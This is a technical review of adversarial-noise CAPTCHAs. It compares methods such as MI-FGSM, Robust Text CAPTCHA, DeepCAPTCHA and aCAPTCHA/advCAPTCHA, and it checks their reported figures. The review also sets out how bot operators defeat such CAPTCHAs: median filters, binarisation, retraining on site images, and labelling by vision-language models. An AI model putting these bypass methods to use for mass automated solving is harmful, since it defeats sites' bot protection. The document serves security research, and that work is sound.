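Distorting the CAPTCHA more reduced people's accuracy more than the solver's. Without noise, people scored 43 percentage points lower on the hard version than on the easy one, while the solver scored 19 points lower. Adding the full noise to the easy version lowered people's accuracy by 5 points and the solver's from 100% to zero. The noise lowered people's accuracy by 5 to 8 points at every level of difficulty, but it was a much better way to separate people from software than further distortion.

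The order of the characters also mattered. When the researchers computed the noise against a version with four separate recognisers, one for each position, the solver still read 95.6% of the easy strings.

The 0% result depends on the operator correctly guessing how the solver will clean the images. The solver used the same two operations that the operator had allowed for when generating the noise. A different filter, such as the median filter, could change the result.

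To improve transfer, the researchers averaged the scores of several recognisers and attacked the average. They call this "ensemble adversarial training", although it involves no training on the noise. In a test on 100 CAPTCHAs, noise computed against a single recogniser left an unseen one with an accuracy of 7 to 23%. Noise computed against three recognisers together reduced that to 3%. The unseen recogniser had the same training data and design as the other three, except for its convolutional network.

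### Momentum and Robust Text CAPTCHA

Momentum is a way to improve transfer from a single surrogate. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) repeats the sign step as I-FGSM does, but takes the sign of a running total of gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and dividing by it puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The momentum factor μ determines how much of the old total carries over. When μ is 0, the method is I-FGSM, and when μ is 1, every past gradient keeps its full weight.

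Suppose that one pixel's scaled gradient is +3, +3 and −1 over three steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it, which leaves it one step brighter. With a μ of 1, the running total is 3, 6 and 5. The total stays positive because the earlier gradients outweigh the brief reversal, so MI-FGSM brightens the pixel all three times.

According to Xu and colleagues, momentum helps an attack avoid getting stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than it could be elsewhere. This also suggests why momentum should help the attack transfer to other networks. The exact position of a local maximum can depend on peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks lack. A direction that keeps raising the loss over several steps is less likely to be specific to one network.

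Shao and colleagues built on MI-FGSM in Robust Text CAPTCHA (RTC), which generates images in two stages. In the first stage, which needs no gradient or surrogate model, a program picks a font and a background image and draws the correct character over a wrong one. It samples pixels from the correct character with a probability of 0.9 and from the wrong one with a probability of 0.4, so the wrong character shows through faintly.

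The second stage takes ten sign steps with a total limit of 0.1 per pixel and a μ of 1. It changes MI-FGSM in several ways:

- It computes the gradient a little ahead of the current picture, where the accumulated momentum would carry it. This is Nesterov's version of momentum.
- It looks for noise that still works when the picture shifts by a few pixels or changes in scale. Computing a separate gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so Shao and colleagues assume that a small shift hardly alters the gradient except by moving it. Averaging over the shifts then amounts to blurring one gradient with a Gaussian filter.
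- It adds random shifts to the colour channels, which makes the pictures more varied.

The blur makes neighbouring pixels more likely to change in the same direction. It removes the finest detail from the gradient, and Shao and colleagues argue that the remaining smoother patterns generalise better between networks.

For noise computed against ResNet50, they reported these recognition rates for single characters:

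| Solver | Clean | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | RTC without the ghost | Full RTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (surrogate) | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet | 88% | 61% | 68% | 62% | 8% | 5% |
| AlexNet | 89% | 61% | 70% | 67% | 16% | 8% |
| GoogLeNet | 99% | 18% | 41% | 34% | 2% | 2% |
| VGG19 | 83% | 57% | 59% | 57% | 5% | 5% |
| DenseNet169 | 97% | 42% | 70% | 63% | 5% | 5% |

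Adding momentum to I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) improved transfer to all five unseen networks by 2 to 7 percentage points, but plain FGSM transferred at least as well as MI-FGSM to each. With full access to Inception v3, repeated steps had beaten a single step for most values of epsilon. Here, a single step already reduced the accuracy of the surrogate, ResNet50, to zero, and further steps probably adapted the noise to details of ResNet50 that the other networks did not share.

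Most of RTC's advantage therefore comes from the other changes to the second stage. With RTC's noise but no ghost character, the unseen networks recognized only 2 to 16% of the characters. Adding the ghost character lowered recognition further for AlexNet and LeNet but made little difference for the other networks.

Shao and colleagues also tested the ghost without the second stage. The five unseen networks then read 19 to 33% of the characters, but ResNet50 read only 0.24%. This gap is hard to explain, because nothing in this version should have targeted ResNet50 specifically. The pictures may still have contained some gradient noise, in which case the ghost alone is weaker than it appears here.

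#### The claim of one in a million

Shao and colleagues say that RTC has a failure rate below one in a million "in general", where a failure means that a solver reads the whole string. They tested it against 16 deep networks, nine simpler classifiers and two commercial OCR services, from Baidu and Huawei. The deep networks were trained on clean characters and recognized more than 80% of them. The OCR services were a weak test because Baidu's recognized only 19% of the clean characters and Huawei's only 4%.

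The paper's rates for four- and six-character strings match the single-character rate raised to the fourth or sixth power, and don't come from running a million trials. AlexNet, for instance, read 7.01% of single RTC characters, and 0.0701⁴ is 24 in a million. Of the eleven solvers with results in the paper's main comparison, six exceed one in a million on four-character strings, and all eleven are below it on six-character strings.

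RTC uses 55 different characters, so random guessing gets 1.8% of characters right. A solver's success rate on four-character CAPTCHAs stays below one in a million only if it reads fewer than 3.2% of characters correctly, which is not much better than guessing. Several networks had accuracy that close to chance.

Raising the rate to a power also assumes that success on one character is independent of success on the next. Shared backgrounds could make this false. In a later test, the network LeNet read 22% of the characters on one background, 7% on another, 2% on a third and none on a fourth. If every string used a single background and all four were equally common, LeNet would read about one four-character string in 1,800, whereas the fourth power of its average rate gives one in 30,000.

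#### Countermeasures and human readers

Shao and colleagues tried three countermeasures that a solver's owner might use. In one, they tested 15 standard image filters as preprocessing for six networks. The best combination, a Gaussian blur with DenseNet169, raised that network's single-character accuracy from 6% to 18%. In another, they trained five networks on adversarial examples, after which AlexNet read 18% of the RTC characters and the others read 2 to 4%. At 18% per character, a solver would read about one four-character string in a thousand. That is roughly a thousand times the advertised failure rate, but it would still meet even the strict 0.6% standard.

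The adversarial training was a fairly mild test because it included no ghost characters and its noise appears to have been capped at 16/255 (about 0.06), compared with RTC's 0.1.

For the third countermeasure, they trained six networks on 1,000 labelled RTC pictures and tested them on four new backgrounds. Average accuracy ranged from 2% to 11% per character. Five of the six networks had learned the training pictures almost perfectly, so the features they learned apparently did not carry over to the new backgrounds. An operator could therefore benefit from changing backgrounds regularly. The experiment did not measure accuracy on new pictures with the old backgrounds, which the owner would face until the operator changed the backgrounds. The training set was also small, with only about 18 pictures for each character.

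Mechanical Turk workers read 91.25% of 400 four-character RTC strings correctly and took 8.5 seconds on average. Shao and colleagues compare this with 89.8% and 7.5 seconds for ordinary CAPTCHAs in another study. That study used different pictures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the noise the way the tests with and without noise in *A blessing in disguise* could. People had the most trouble with the letter "l", which they read correctly 81.25% of the time and otherwise mostly mistook for an "i", so an operator could leave "l" out.

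## DeepCAPTCHA and the removal of noise by filters

Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, found that filters remove plain adversarial noise, including FGSM's, too easily for a secure CAPTCHA. They therefore made filtering part of the design of DeepCAPTCHA, which uses photographs. The operator's program runs a filter over each noisy picture before serving it, and strengthens the noise if the filter has undone its effect. Shao and colleagues, whose work came later, tried filters on their noise after designing it.

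### One noisy picture and twelve answers

A DeepCAPTCHA challenge shows one large, noisy photograph of an object and a set of small photographs of different kinds of objects. The user clicks the small photograph that shows the same kind of object as the large one. If the large photograph shows a sheepdog, the right answer is the small photograph of another sheepdog. Typed answers would have caused problems because an object can have several names and the site would have to handle every user's language.

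The noise is meant to make a network assign the large photograph to a wrong class, which the program picks at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Osadchy and colleagues call this the deceiving class, and it never appears among the answers. The operator takes a new large photograph from the web each time and discards the clean version so that someone running a solver cannot look it up.

With twelve answers, a random guess is right one time in 12, and two guesses in a row are right one time in 144, or 0.7%. Osadchy and colleagues allow programs a success rate of at most 1.5%, so each user has to solve two challenges. They set four requirements for the noise:

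1. It misleads the target network at least 98.5% of the time.
2. It is very difficult to remove by any computationally efficient means, such as a filter or a trained model.
3. It is small enough that people still recognise the object.
4. A program can compute it quickly, because a large service might need millions of challenges per second.

On photographs, FGSM nearly met the first requirement, with 97.8%, and it is fast. It failed the second.

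### How a filter undoes a sign step

MNIST digits are white on black, with few grey pixels. Thresholding them at the midpoint therefore removes FGSM noise, as binarisation did for text CAPTCHAs. In a test on 1,000 digits with FGSM noise, thresholding restored the correct classification for 97.6%.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a small window around it, so the result is black if most of the window is black. On a black background, FGSM brightens some pixels but leaves others at 0, because clipping prevents it from making them darker. If nine of the 25 pixels in a 5-by-5 window have risen to 64 out of 255 and the other sixteen are still at 0, the middle value is 0 and the filter removes the noise at that point.

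The 5-by-5 median filter restored only 55.2% of the FGSM digits, probably because the window was too large for pictures 28 pixels high. A vertical stroke two pixels wide fills only ten of the window's 25 pixels, so the filter erases it along with the noise. Smaller windows did not do much better in a test in *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). With an epsilon of about 0.3, the network classified 54% of the noisy digits correctly without a filter, 59 to 61% after a 3-by-3 or 2-by-2 median filter, and 92% after thresholding.

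Simple thresholding generally fails on photographs, which contain every shade between black and white, but a median filter can still work. Suppose that part of a photograph is a flat grey surface with a brightness of 100 out of 255, and that FGSM uses an epsilon of 8. Every pixel is then either 92 or 108:

```
Before                      After a 3-by-3 median filter

108   92   92  108   92      ·    ·    ·    ·    ·
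 92  108   92   92  108      ·   92   92   92    ·
 92   92  108  108   92      ·   92   92   92    ·
108   92   92   92  108      ·   92   92   92    ·
 92  108   92  108   92      ·    ·    ·    ·    ·
```

The dots mark pixels whose windows reach outside the patch. The window around the central pixel holds six 92s and three 108s. The fifth of the nine values in order of size is 92, so the central pixel changes from 108 to 92.

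The filter has broken the pattern of signs that FGSM depends on, although it has not restored the original brightness of 100. In a linear recogniser with weights of equal size, all nine central pixels pushed the score the same way before filtering. Afterwards, six still push that way and three push the other way, so the combined effect falls to a third. The grey surface looks slightly darker, which hardly matters to a person or a classifier.

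Osadchy and colleagues say the filter works because FGSM noise is small, depends only weakly on the picture and resembles "salt and pepper" noise. The resemblance is loose, since salt-and-pepper noise consists of scattered black and white dots, whereas FGSM changed 99.4% of the pixels in the photographs that Xu, Evans and Qi tested. But in both cases a pixel's error often differs from those of its neighbours, and a median filter relies on such differences to remove noise.

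#### FGSM and optimised noise on photographs

Osadchy and colleagues compared FGSM with Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation method on 1,000 photographs. FGSM took a third of a second per picture, while the optimisation method took two minutes and reached the chosen wrong class only 85.2% of the time because the researchers had to restrict its iterations. A 5-by-5 median filter restored the right class for 60.8% of the FGSM pictures and 16.2% of the optimised ones, both far above the 1.5% limit.

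Xu, Evans and Qi found the opposite ranking. On ImageNet photographs, a 3-by-3 median filter raised accuracy from 1% to 33% under FGSM, but to between 77% and 79% under the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the noise's Euclidean length. The Carlini-Wagner noise was at most about a third as long as FGSM's. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes the filter's success partly to the attack's goal of changing the picture as little as possible. The size of the noise may therefore matter more than the method that produced it. Osadchy and colleagues do not report the size of their two kinds of noise, so it is unclear whether size also explains their ranking.

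### Immutable adversarial noise

Osadchy and colleagues call their solution immutable adversarial noise. It keeps FGSM's sign step for speed and adds a target and a test:

1. Take a photograph I of a known class and pick a deceiving class d at random.
2. Repeat the targeted sign step, I ← I − ε · sign(∇J(I, d)), until the network assigns the picture to class d with a confidence of at least 0.8.
3. Apply a 5-by-5 median filter to a copy of the picture and run the network on the copy.
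4. If the network gives the copy its true class, increase ε and run the sign steps again. Otherwise, serve the unfiltered picture.

Here ε is the size of each step. The total change to a pixel can be several times larger because the procedure, unlike I-FGSM, does not keep each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. ε started at 5, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255, and rose by 5 each time the filter succeeded.

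In one example, the network recognised a Shetland sheepdog with a confidence of 0.67. With the noise, it classified the dog as a tandem bicycle with a confidence of 0.98. After filtering, it classified the dog as a chainlink fence with a confidence of 0.15. The filter had removed some of the noise's effect, but enough remained to prevent a correct classification. The algorithm accepts any wrong classification at this stage.

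The method needs a target because plain FGSM often changes a photograph's classification only to a similar class, as Kurakin and colleagues also noted. Repeating the steps also makes the noise depend more on the particular picture, which Osadchy and colleagues say prevents standard filters from removing it.

All 1,000 test photographs misled the network both before and after the median filter was applied. They still misled it after filtering because the algorithm does not stop until the filter fails. Generation took 1.01 seconds per picture on a 2014 graphics card. Osadchy and colleagues consider this fast enough, but generating a million challenges per second at that speed would take about a million such cards.

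DeepCAPTCHA also describes immutable noise as unlikely to exist for black-and-white digits. But He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found noise on MNIST that thresholding did not remove. They used a slow optimisation method and checked the thresholded picture after every step. The method worked on every digit they attacked, but the noise had an average Euclidean length of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without thresholding.

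### Tests against solvers

Osadchy and colleagues assumed that the solver's owner knows the operator's network and algorithm but does not have the clean source photographs. They first tried seven filters on 1,000 noisy pictures. The median filter restored none of them, as expected, and neither did a simple averaging filter. The other five, including non-local means and wavelet denoising, restored between 0.1% and 0.3%.

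The noise, computed on the convolutional network CNN-F, also transferred well to other classifiers. Three other convolutional networks trained on the same photographs recognised 56 to 61% of the clean pictures and at most 0.1% of the noisy ones. The accuracy of a linear support vector machine that used hand-designed image features fell from 24% to 0.5%.

These rates are hard to compare with the 1.5% limit because the tests counted a success only if the network's first choice among 1,000 classes was right. A DeepCAPTCHA challenge offers twelve answers, so random guessing solves 8.3% of single challenges, many times the highest rate in the filter tests. Osadchy and colleagues did not report how often a network would pick the right answer from the twelve, as a solver must.

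#### Retraining

Next, they retrained CNN-F in five rounds, adding 2,000 noisy pictures each time. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 7.7% of the noisy pictures from earlier rounds, and the best result was 13%. Both figures exceed the limit, even with 1,000 classes to choose from, so a CAPTCHA that kept using the old noise would be vulnerable to a retrained network.

Fresh noise computed against each retrained network still misled it every time. A committee of the networks from all the rounds recognised 1.1% of the newest pictures. Under DeepCAPTCHA, the operator therefore responds to a solver that retrains by retraining too. Osadchy and colleagues argue that this favours the operator, who knows the right labels, while the solver's owner has to pay people for them. But the operator also has to guess how the solver has changed, which the researchers did not have to do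 in the experiment because they had the retrained networks.

#### Subtracting the noise

Osadchy and colleagues also tested whether noise from one picture could help clean another. If the noise that turns lions into roosters is similar for all lions, an attacker could compute it on other lion photographs and subtract it from the challenge. This broke 3 of 1,200 challenges, or 0.25%. On MNIST, the same approach removed the noise that turned a "1" into a "2" from all 200 test pictures, with 90% needing only one attempt. Photographs of lions differ much more from one another than handwritten 1s do. The researchers concluded that a secure design needs photographs of varied objects. The results also suggest a weakness in text CAPTCHAs that use one font and a plain background, although the researchers did not test any.

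None of this stops a solver's owner from forwarding challenges to paid human workers, since the noise leaves the pictures readable for people.

### The usability study

Osadchy and colleagues tested DeepCAPTCHA on 472 participants recruited through Microworkers, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant received ten challenges, with 8 to 20 possible answers per challenge. The researchers discarded 182 of the 4,720 results because they came from people who took very long or got at most 10% right.

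The table gives their results for single challenges. The last two columns follow from these results, assuming the two challenges in a session are independent.

| Answers shown | Solved by people | Average time | People solve two in a row | Guessing solves two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.2% | 6.0 s | 79.5% | 1.56% |
| 12 | 86.7% | 7.7 s | 75.1% | 0.69% |
| 16 | 80.0% | 8.4 s | 64.0% | 0.39% |
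| 20 | 74.4% | 9.7 s | 55.3% | 0.25% |

Osadchy and colleagues wanted people to pass more than 75% of the time and to take no more than 15 seconds on average. They recommend twelve answers, which barely meets the target for passing but takes people 15.3 seconds. With eight answers, people pass more often and finish faster, but guessing succeeds slightly more often than the 1.5% limit allows. No version met all three targets, though the misses are small and people might get faster with practice.

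A failure rate of 13% per challenge is high for a test that should be easy. The study included no clean photographs, so it cannot show how many of the failures were due to the noise. Some may come from ImageNet, which has many similar classes. Osadchy and colleagues list a set of at least 1,000 dissimilar classes as future work.

### Stronger noise is easier to see

The algorithm gets past the filter by making the noise larger, and Osadchy and colleagues acknowledge that this noise is more noticeable than earlier kinds. In *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2026), Litman and Hajaj, who redesigned the method, call this visible noise a critical drawback. With other filters, the operator faces the same choice between noise that a filter can remove and noise that people notice. Gaussian blurring works well only against small perturbations, according to *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations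 against Image Filters* (2020). Xu, Evans and Qi warn that strengthening the noise to defeat a filter can make a picture unrecognisable.

He and colleagues showed that how visible the noise must be depends on the filter. They treated a median filter as part of the classifier and searched for the smallest noise that misled the two together. On MNIST, the noise that survived a 3-by-3 filter had an average length of 1.29, slightly less than the 1.38 needed without a filter. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.205 with a 2-by-2 filter and 0.214 without one. Noise can therefore survive a known median filter without being more visible. DeepCAPTCHA has to make its noise more visible because it uses the filter only as a final check, and the gradient does not account for the filter's effect. However, He and colleagues' noise only had to survive the filter they had built in, and larger noise may hold up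 better against filters that the operator did not expect.

An operator can also use visible changes instead of subtle noise. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) argue that hidden noise is too specific to one model, and that a CAPTCHA can use large visible changes if people can easily look past them. They laid regular patterns of circles, diamonds or squares over photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. Circles lowered the accuracy of five classifiers by 21 to 64 percentage points at 20% opacity, and by 70 to 91 points at 50% opacity. Adding FGSM noise to the patterns generally worsened the trade-off between misleading the classifier and preserving the image. The classifiers had not trained on the patterns, and the study measured image quality by formula, without human participants.

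### Assumptions that have failed

When Osadchy and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in March 2016, they had good reasons to think that adversarial noise would remain a problem for solvers. In the 2017 version, they wrote that no existing technology could sort pictures into 1,000 or more classes while resisting adversarial examples. Radial basis function networks were more resistant, but nobody could train them on that many classes.

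Such classifiers now exist, including both convolutional networks and transformers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists 1,000-class ImageNet models that correctly classify 39 to 54% of photographs under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an epsilon of 4/255. The same models correctly classify 70 to 79% of clean photographs, more than CNN-F did in 2017. An epsilon of 4/255 is smaller than a single starting step of DeepCAPTCHA's noise, so these figures do not measure how well the models would classify DeepCAPTCHA's pictures.

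DeepCAPTCHA also relied on noise computed against one network to mislead every other program that could do the task. In 2017 those programs were other image classifiers. Today a solver can include a vision-language model, a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), PGD noise computed against a published image classifier had minimal effect on such a model, which then labelled the noisy pictures so that the classifier could retrain on them without human help. The experiment did not include immutable noise. If the result also holds for that noise, the solver's owner no longer has to pay people for labels, and the operator loses the cost advantage that Osadchy and colleagues counted on.

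## Two systems tested against many solvers: aCAPTCHA and advCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA on a busy site faces many solvers, and the operator doesn't know which network each one uses or how it cleans the picture. Shi, Xu and colleagues built aCAPTCHA, a laboratory system for this situation, in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019). It tests noisy challenges against nine solvers and ten ways of cleaning a picture. Several of them later worked on advCAPTCHA, a text CAPTCHA that ran on an online platform with close to a billion users, according to *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (2020).

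### Designing for an unknown solver

Because the noise in a CAPTCHA can be visible, Shi and colleagues added as much as users would tolerate. They had no formula for this limit, so they set it by experience and small trials. They also assumed that neither side knows the other's model. In their scenario, the solver's owner has read the research on adversarial examples and can tell that the site adds noise, but does not know the operator's surrogate model or method and never sees the clean images.

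They started from four existing attacks, all slower than FGSM. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the gradient to find the most influential pixel, changes it, and repeats until the network misclassifies the image. The other three are versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack that measure the size of a change by its Euclidean length (L2), by the number of altered pixels (L0), or by the largest change to any pixel (L∞), as FGSM does.

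The test CAPTCHAs were strings of handwritten MNIST digits. LeNet, a small convolutional network, read 95.87% of the clean strings correctly. All four attacks, computed against LeNet itself, reduced its accuracy to zero. But when the researchers smoothed and binarised the images from the L∞ attack first, LeNet read 94.15% of them correctly.

Shi and colleagues explain that only the shape of the characters matters in a text CAPTCHA, so a solver can discard colour, background and shades of grey along with the noise. *A blessing in disguise* treats this cleaning as part of the recogniser, an approach that Shi and colleagues rejected. They say that noise that survives both a filter and binarisation makes the characters unreadable, but in the tests in *A blessing in disguise*, such noise reduced people's accuracy only slightly.

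### Noise in the frequency domain

For text, Shi and colleagues added the noise in the frequency domain instead. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are broad waves that carry a character's general shape, and the high frequencies are fine ripples that carry its edges. Changing the strength of one wave alters pixels across the whole picture.

The frequency version of JSMA works as follows:

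1. Transform the picture into waves.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how strongly each wave affects the recogniser's score for the correct answer.
3. Exclude the low frequencies, so that people can still see the character's basic shape.
4. Change the wave that lowers the score most, together with its neighbours.
5. Transform the result back into pixels, and repeat until the recogniser is wrong.

The three Carlini-Wagner attacks have frequency versions that work the same way. Shi and colleagues found that this noise changes the outlines of characters in ways that filters and binarisation cannot repair. Binarisation may even make the damage permanent, because once the noise has pushed a pixel at the edge of a stroke across the threshold, binarisation turns it fully black or white.

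The table shows how often LeNet read a whole string when the researchers computed the noise against LeNet.

| Attack | Pixel noise, no cleaning | Pixel noise, smoothed and binarised | Frequency noise, no cleaning | Frequency noise, smoothed and binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.00% | 37.71% | 0.01% | 11.66% |
| L2 | 0.00% | 64.70% | 0.00% | 3.50% |
| L0 | 0.00% | 7.54% | 0.00% | 6.19% |
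| L∞ | 0.00% | 94.15% | 0.00% | 6.56% |

Without cleaning, the two kinds of noise look equally strong. With it, the frequency noise is much stronger for every attack except L0.

Other networks recovered more than LeNet did from the same smoothed and binarised pictures, whose JSMA frequency noise was computed against LeNet. NetInNet read 28% of the strings, and a maxout network read 38%. Two older kinds of classifier, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, read none with any of the filters.

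The maxout network's 38% depended heavily on the choice of filter. It fell to 0.13% when a Gaussian blur replaced the smoothing filter, and to zero with a filter that replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby. A solver's owner can try several filters and keep the best, so the 38% is the figure that matters to an operator. Smoothing may work well here because it weakens fine detail, which is where aCAPTCHA puts its noise. Shao and colleagues later blurred the gradient in Robust Text CAPTCHA so that their noise formed broader patterns.

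The preprint covers nine filters and binarisation. In the 2021 journal version, Shi and colleagues raised the number of cleaning methods to twelve by adding dilation, which expands bright areas, and closing, which expands them and then shrinks them again. Both fill small gaps in the strokes of white digits, and both restored more of the solvers' accuracy than the filters did. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge there that the noise may have transferred easily because all five text solvers had learned from the same set of digits.

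#### What the string rates measure

The preprint describes four-digit strings, but the journal version reports the same LeNet rates for six-digit strings. The arithmetic supports six. A solver that gets 99.3% of single digits right would read 0.993⁶, or 95.87%, of six-digit strings correctly. The 94.15% and 37.71% in the table are 0.99⁶ and 0.85⁶. Shi and colleagues therefore seem to have measured accuracy on single digits and calculated the accuracy on whole strings from it, much as Shao and colleagues did.

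This calculation assumes independence, which is plausible here because the strings are unrelated digits placed side by side without overlap. But with this layout, the solver never had to work out where one character ends and the next begins, which is a large part of the difficulty in a crowded text CAPTCHA.

Raising a small rate to the sixth power also brings it close to zero. A network that reads single digits with up to 19% accuracy, nearly twice what guessing achieves, would still have a string rate that rounds to 0.00%. The zeros in the table therefore do not show that the noise made every digit unreadable to the network.

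### Solvers that adapt

Shi and colleagues then tested LeNet with three published defences. They computed frequency noise against the maxout network and binarised every picture before passing it to LeNet. With binarisation alone, LeNet recognised none of the strings.

Defensive distillation raised LeNet's success to between 5 and 7%, depending on the attack. It trains a network on the softened outputs of another, which makes its gradients less useful to an attacker but gives little protection against an operator who takes the gradients from a surrogate. Thermometer encoding raised success to between 8 and 12%. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column in a thermometer, to make the network respond less linearly.

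Adversarial training worked better. When LeNet was trained on noise computed against itself and NetInNet, it read 21 to 28% of the strings. Adding noise computed against the maxout network, the operator's surrogate, raised the range to 39 to 49%. These figures fit strings of four digits, because a per-digit accuracy of 83.5% gives 0.835⁴, or 48.61%. The same accuracy would give 34% on six digits, so the figures are not directly comparable with the rates in the table.

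Shi and colleagues still call their CAPTCHAs resilient, arguing that a solver's owner could not know which networks and methods the operator uses. The lower range already allows for an unknown surrogate, but not for an unknown method, since the training noise came from the same four attacks. An owner who guessed the method wrong would probably do worse. But the experiment did not combine adversarial training with smoothing, which had helped LeNet without retraining, so a determined owner may be able to exceed 49%.

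A simpler way to adapt is to train the solver on labelled pictures from the site itself. Shao and colleagues criticise both aCAPTCHA and advCAPTCHA for leaving this out. The journal version of aCAPTCHA treats such retraining as similar to adversarial training and relies on the results above. But a solver's owner who trains on the site's pictures has the operator's exact noise and doesn't need to guess the method or the surrogate.

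### Photographs

For photographs, Shi and colleagues added the noise directly to the pixels. Solvers cannot usefully binarise photographs, so the main reason for using the frequency domain does not apply. The researchers modified JSMA to alter several neighbouring pixels at a time, for speed, and to make at least K changes even if the network already misclassifies the image. With K set to 50, it keeps adding noise long after an ordinary attack might have stopped.

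Transfer depended heavily on the surrogate. ResNet50 recognised 63.8% of the clean photographs. With JSMA noise, it recognised 10% when the noise was computed against NetInNet, 1.9% against GoogLeNet, and 0.1% against VGG. L2 noise computed against GoogLeNet transferred poorly. ResNet50 still recognised 26% of those photographs, and 33% after smoothing. An operator who tested only one surrogate could easily misjudge how strong the noise is.

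As with DeepCAPTCHA, these recognition rates are not pass rates. The researchers asked people to find a photograph of the same kind of object among ten, a challenge that random guessing solves a tenth of the time. They did not test retrained solvers on photographs, because training networks on ImageNet needed too much computation.

### The volunteers' results

The researchers recruited 125 volunteers, mostly aged 16 to 30, on their university campus. About 90% of them used a smartphone. The range in the last row covers five noise levels, from K = 10 to K = 50.

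| CAPTCHA | Solved without noise | Solved with noise | Average time without noise | Average time with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 92.8% | 88.0% | 8.6 s | 8.6 s |
| Six digits | 87.2% | 82.2% | 9.7 s | 10.2 s |
| Photographs | 80.0% | 79.2–81.6% | 19.7 s | 11.5–15.3 s |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the noisy and clean versions are about equally usable. For text CAPTCHAs, the noise lowered people's success rate by about 5 percentage points, in line with *A blessing in disguise*. That drop is small relative to the success rate, but it raised the failure rate on four-digit CAPTCHAs by about two-thirds, from 7.2% to 12%.

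According to Yan and El Ahmad's *Captcha Robustness* (2011), a commonly accepted goal is for people to solve a CAPTCHA at least 90% of the time and programs at most 0.01% of the time. People solved at least 90% of the clean four-digit strings, but just under 90% of those with noise. They fell short of 90% on the six-digit strings and the photographs even without noise.

Volunteers solved the noisy photographs faster than the clean ones, more likely because of practice than because of the noise, as the researchers also suggest. Every volunteer saw the clean photographs first. Practice could also have hidden some loss of accuracy. Many failures had little to do with noise, since volunteers often could not tell what a photograph showed, and small screens may have made this worse.

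Longer strings are harder for solvers but also for people. The two extra digits lowered human accuracy by about 6 percentage points, slightly more than the noise did.

### advCAPTCHA on a live platform

When Shi and colleagues published the preprint, two internet companies had shown that they intended to adopt aCAPTCHA. Zhang and colleagues still class it as laboratory evidence in their 2026 survey. They found no evidence of sustained operation for any adversarial CAPTCHA on their list, but the list does not include advCAPTCHA.

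*Text Captcha Is Dead?* objects that some earlier designs need to know the solver in advance, and that others cannot adapt when attackers change their behaviour. advCAPTCHA addresses both problems by learning from the solvers that visit the site. The platform already estimated how likely each user was to be an attacker. It served the noisy pictures to suspected attackers and treated their answers as the hidden solver's responses to queries.

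An answer to a text CAPTCHA gives the operator more information than a pass or a fail. Suppose the picture shows "7KQX" and the suspect types "1KQX". The operator learns that this solver read the noisy "7" as a "1" and that the noise on the other three characters failed. With many such answers, the operator can adjust a surrogate until it makes the same mistakes as the solver, then compute the next noise against the surrogate. The attack on D-CAPTCHA similarly trained its surrogate on labels from the target models. If the solver's owner changes the network, its mistakes change too, and the operator can adjust the surrogate again.

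This reduces the advantage a solver's owner gains by acting last. In the laboratory, aCAPTCHA's noise stayed fixed while LeNet was retrained. On the platform, the operator could respond to a retrained solver, but only after it had appeared and answered some challenges. Shao and colleagues object that such queries make the system slower and more complex, and that the operator has to judge a user's risk before an answer is useful. They prefer noise that transfers without feedback.

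Serving the noise selectively also protects ordinary users. Suppose the risk system wrongly suspects 2% of them, and the noise lowers their success rate by 5 percentage points, as it did for aCAPTCHA's volunteers. The success rate across all ordinary users then falls by 0.1 percentage points. Only the misjudged users are affected, but they may be the same people each time, for example because they share a network with an attacker.

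#### How much the noise reduced solvers' success

advCAPTCHA significantly reduced attackers' success in the online study. It did not come close to stopping them, however. Shao and colleagues put the solvers' remaining recognition rate above 30%, going by the results in *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, and give this as a main reason for designing their own system.

In deployment, adversarial CAPTCHAs still lowered solvers' success rates, but not to the zeros seen in the laboratory. A rate above 30% is closer to what aCAPTCHA's solvers achieved after they cleaned the pictures or retrained. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the pictures and solvers were different. But it is also what one would expect if solvers outside the laboratory routinely clean their pictures, which would make aCAPTCHA's tests without cleaning the least realistic.

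Live traffic is also harder to interpret than a test set because the operator cannot be sure which answers come from programs. If people typed a fifth of the suspicious answers and got 88% of those right, the operator would record a success rate of about 18% even if the noise stopped every program. These people could be customers wrongly flagged as suspicious or workers paid by an attacker. Their answers would also distort the adaptation, because a surrogate trained on them would learn to reproduce human answers.

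### Cheap retries

A solver that fails one challenge can usually ask for another. If it passes each one with probability p, independently of the others, then it needs 1/p attempts on average, and its chance of passing at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A solver with a 96% success rate needs 1.04 attempts on average. At 30%, it needs 3.3, and it gets through within five attempts 83% of the time. That drop of 66 percentage points makes the solver about three times as slow, while a drop of less than one point, from 1% to 0.01%, makes it a hundred times as slow. Designers therefore ask for success rates far below any that advCAPTCHA achieved.

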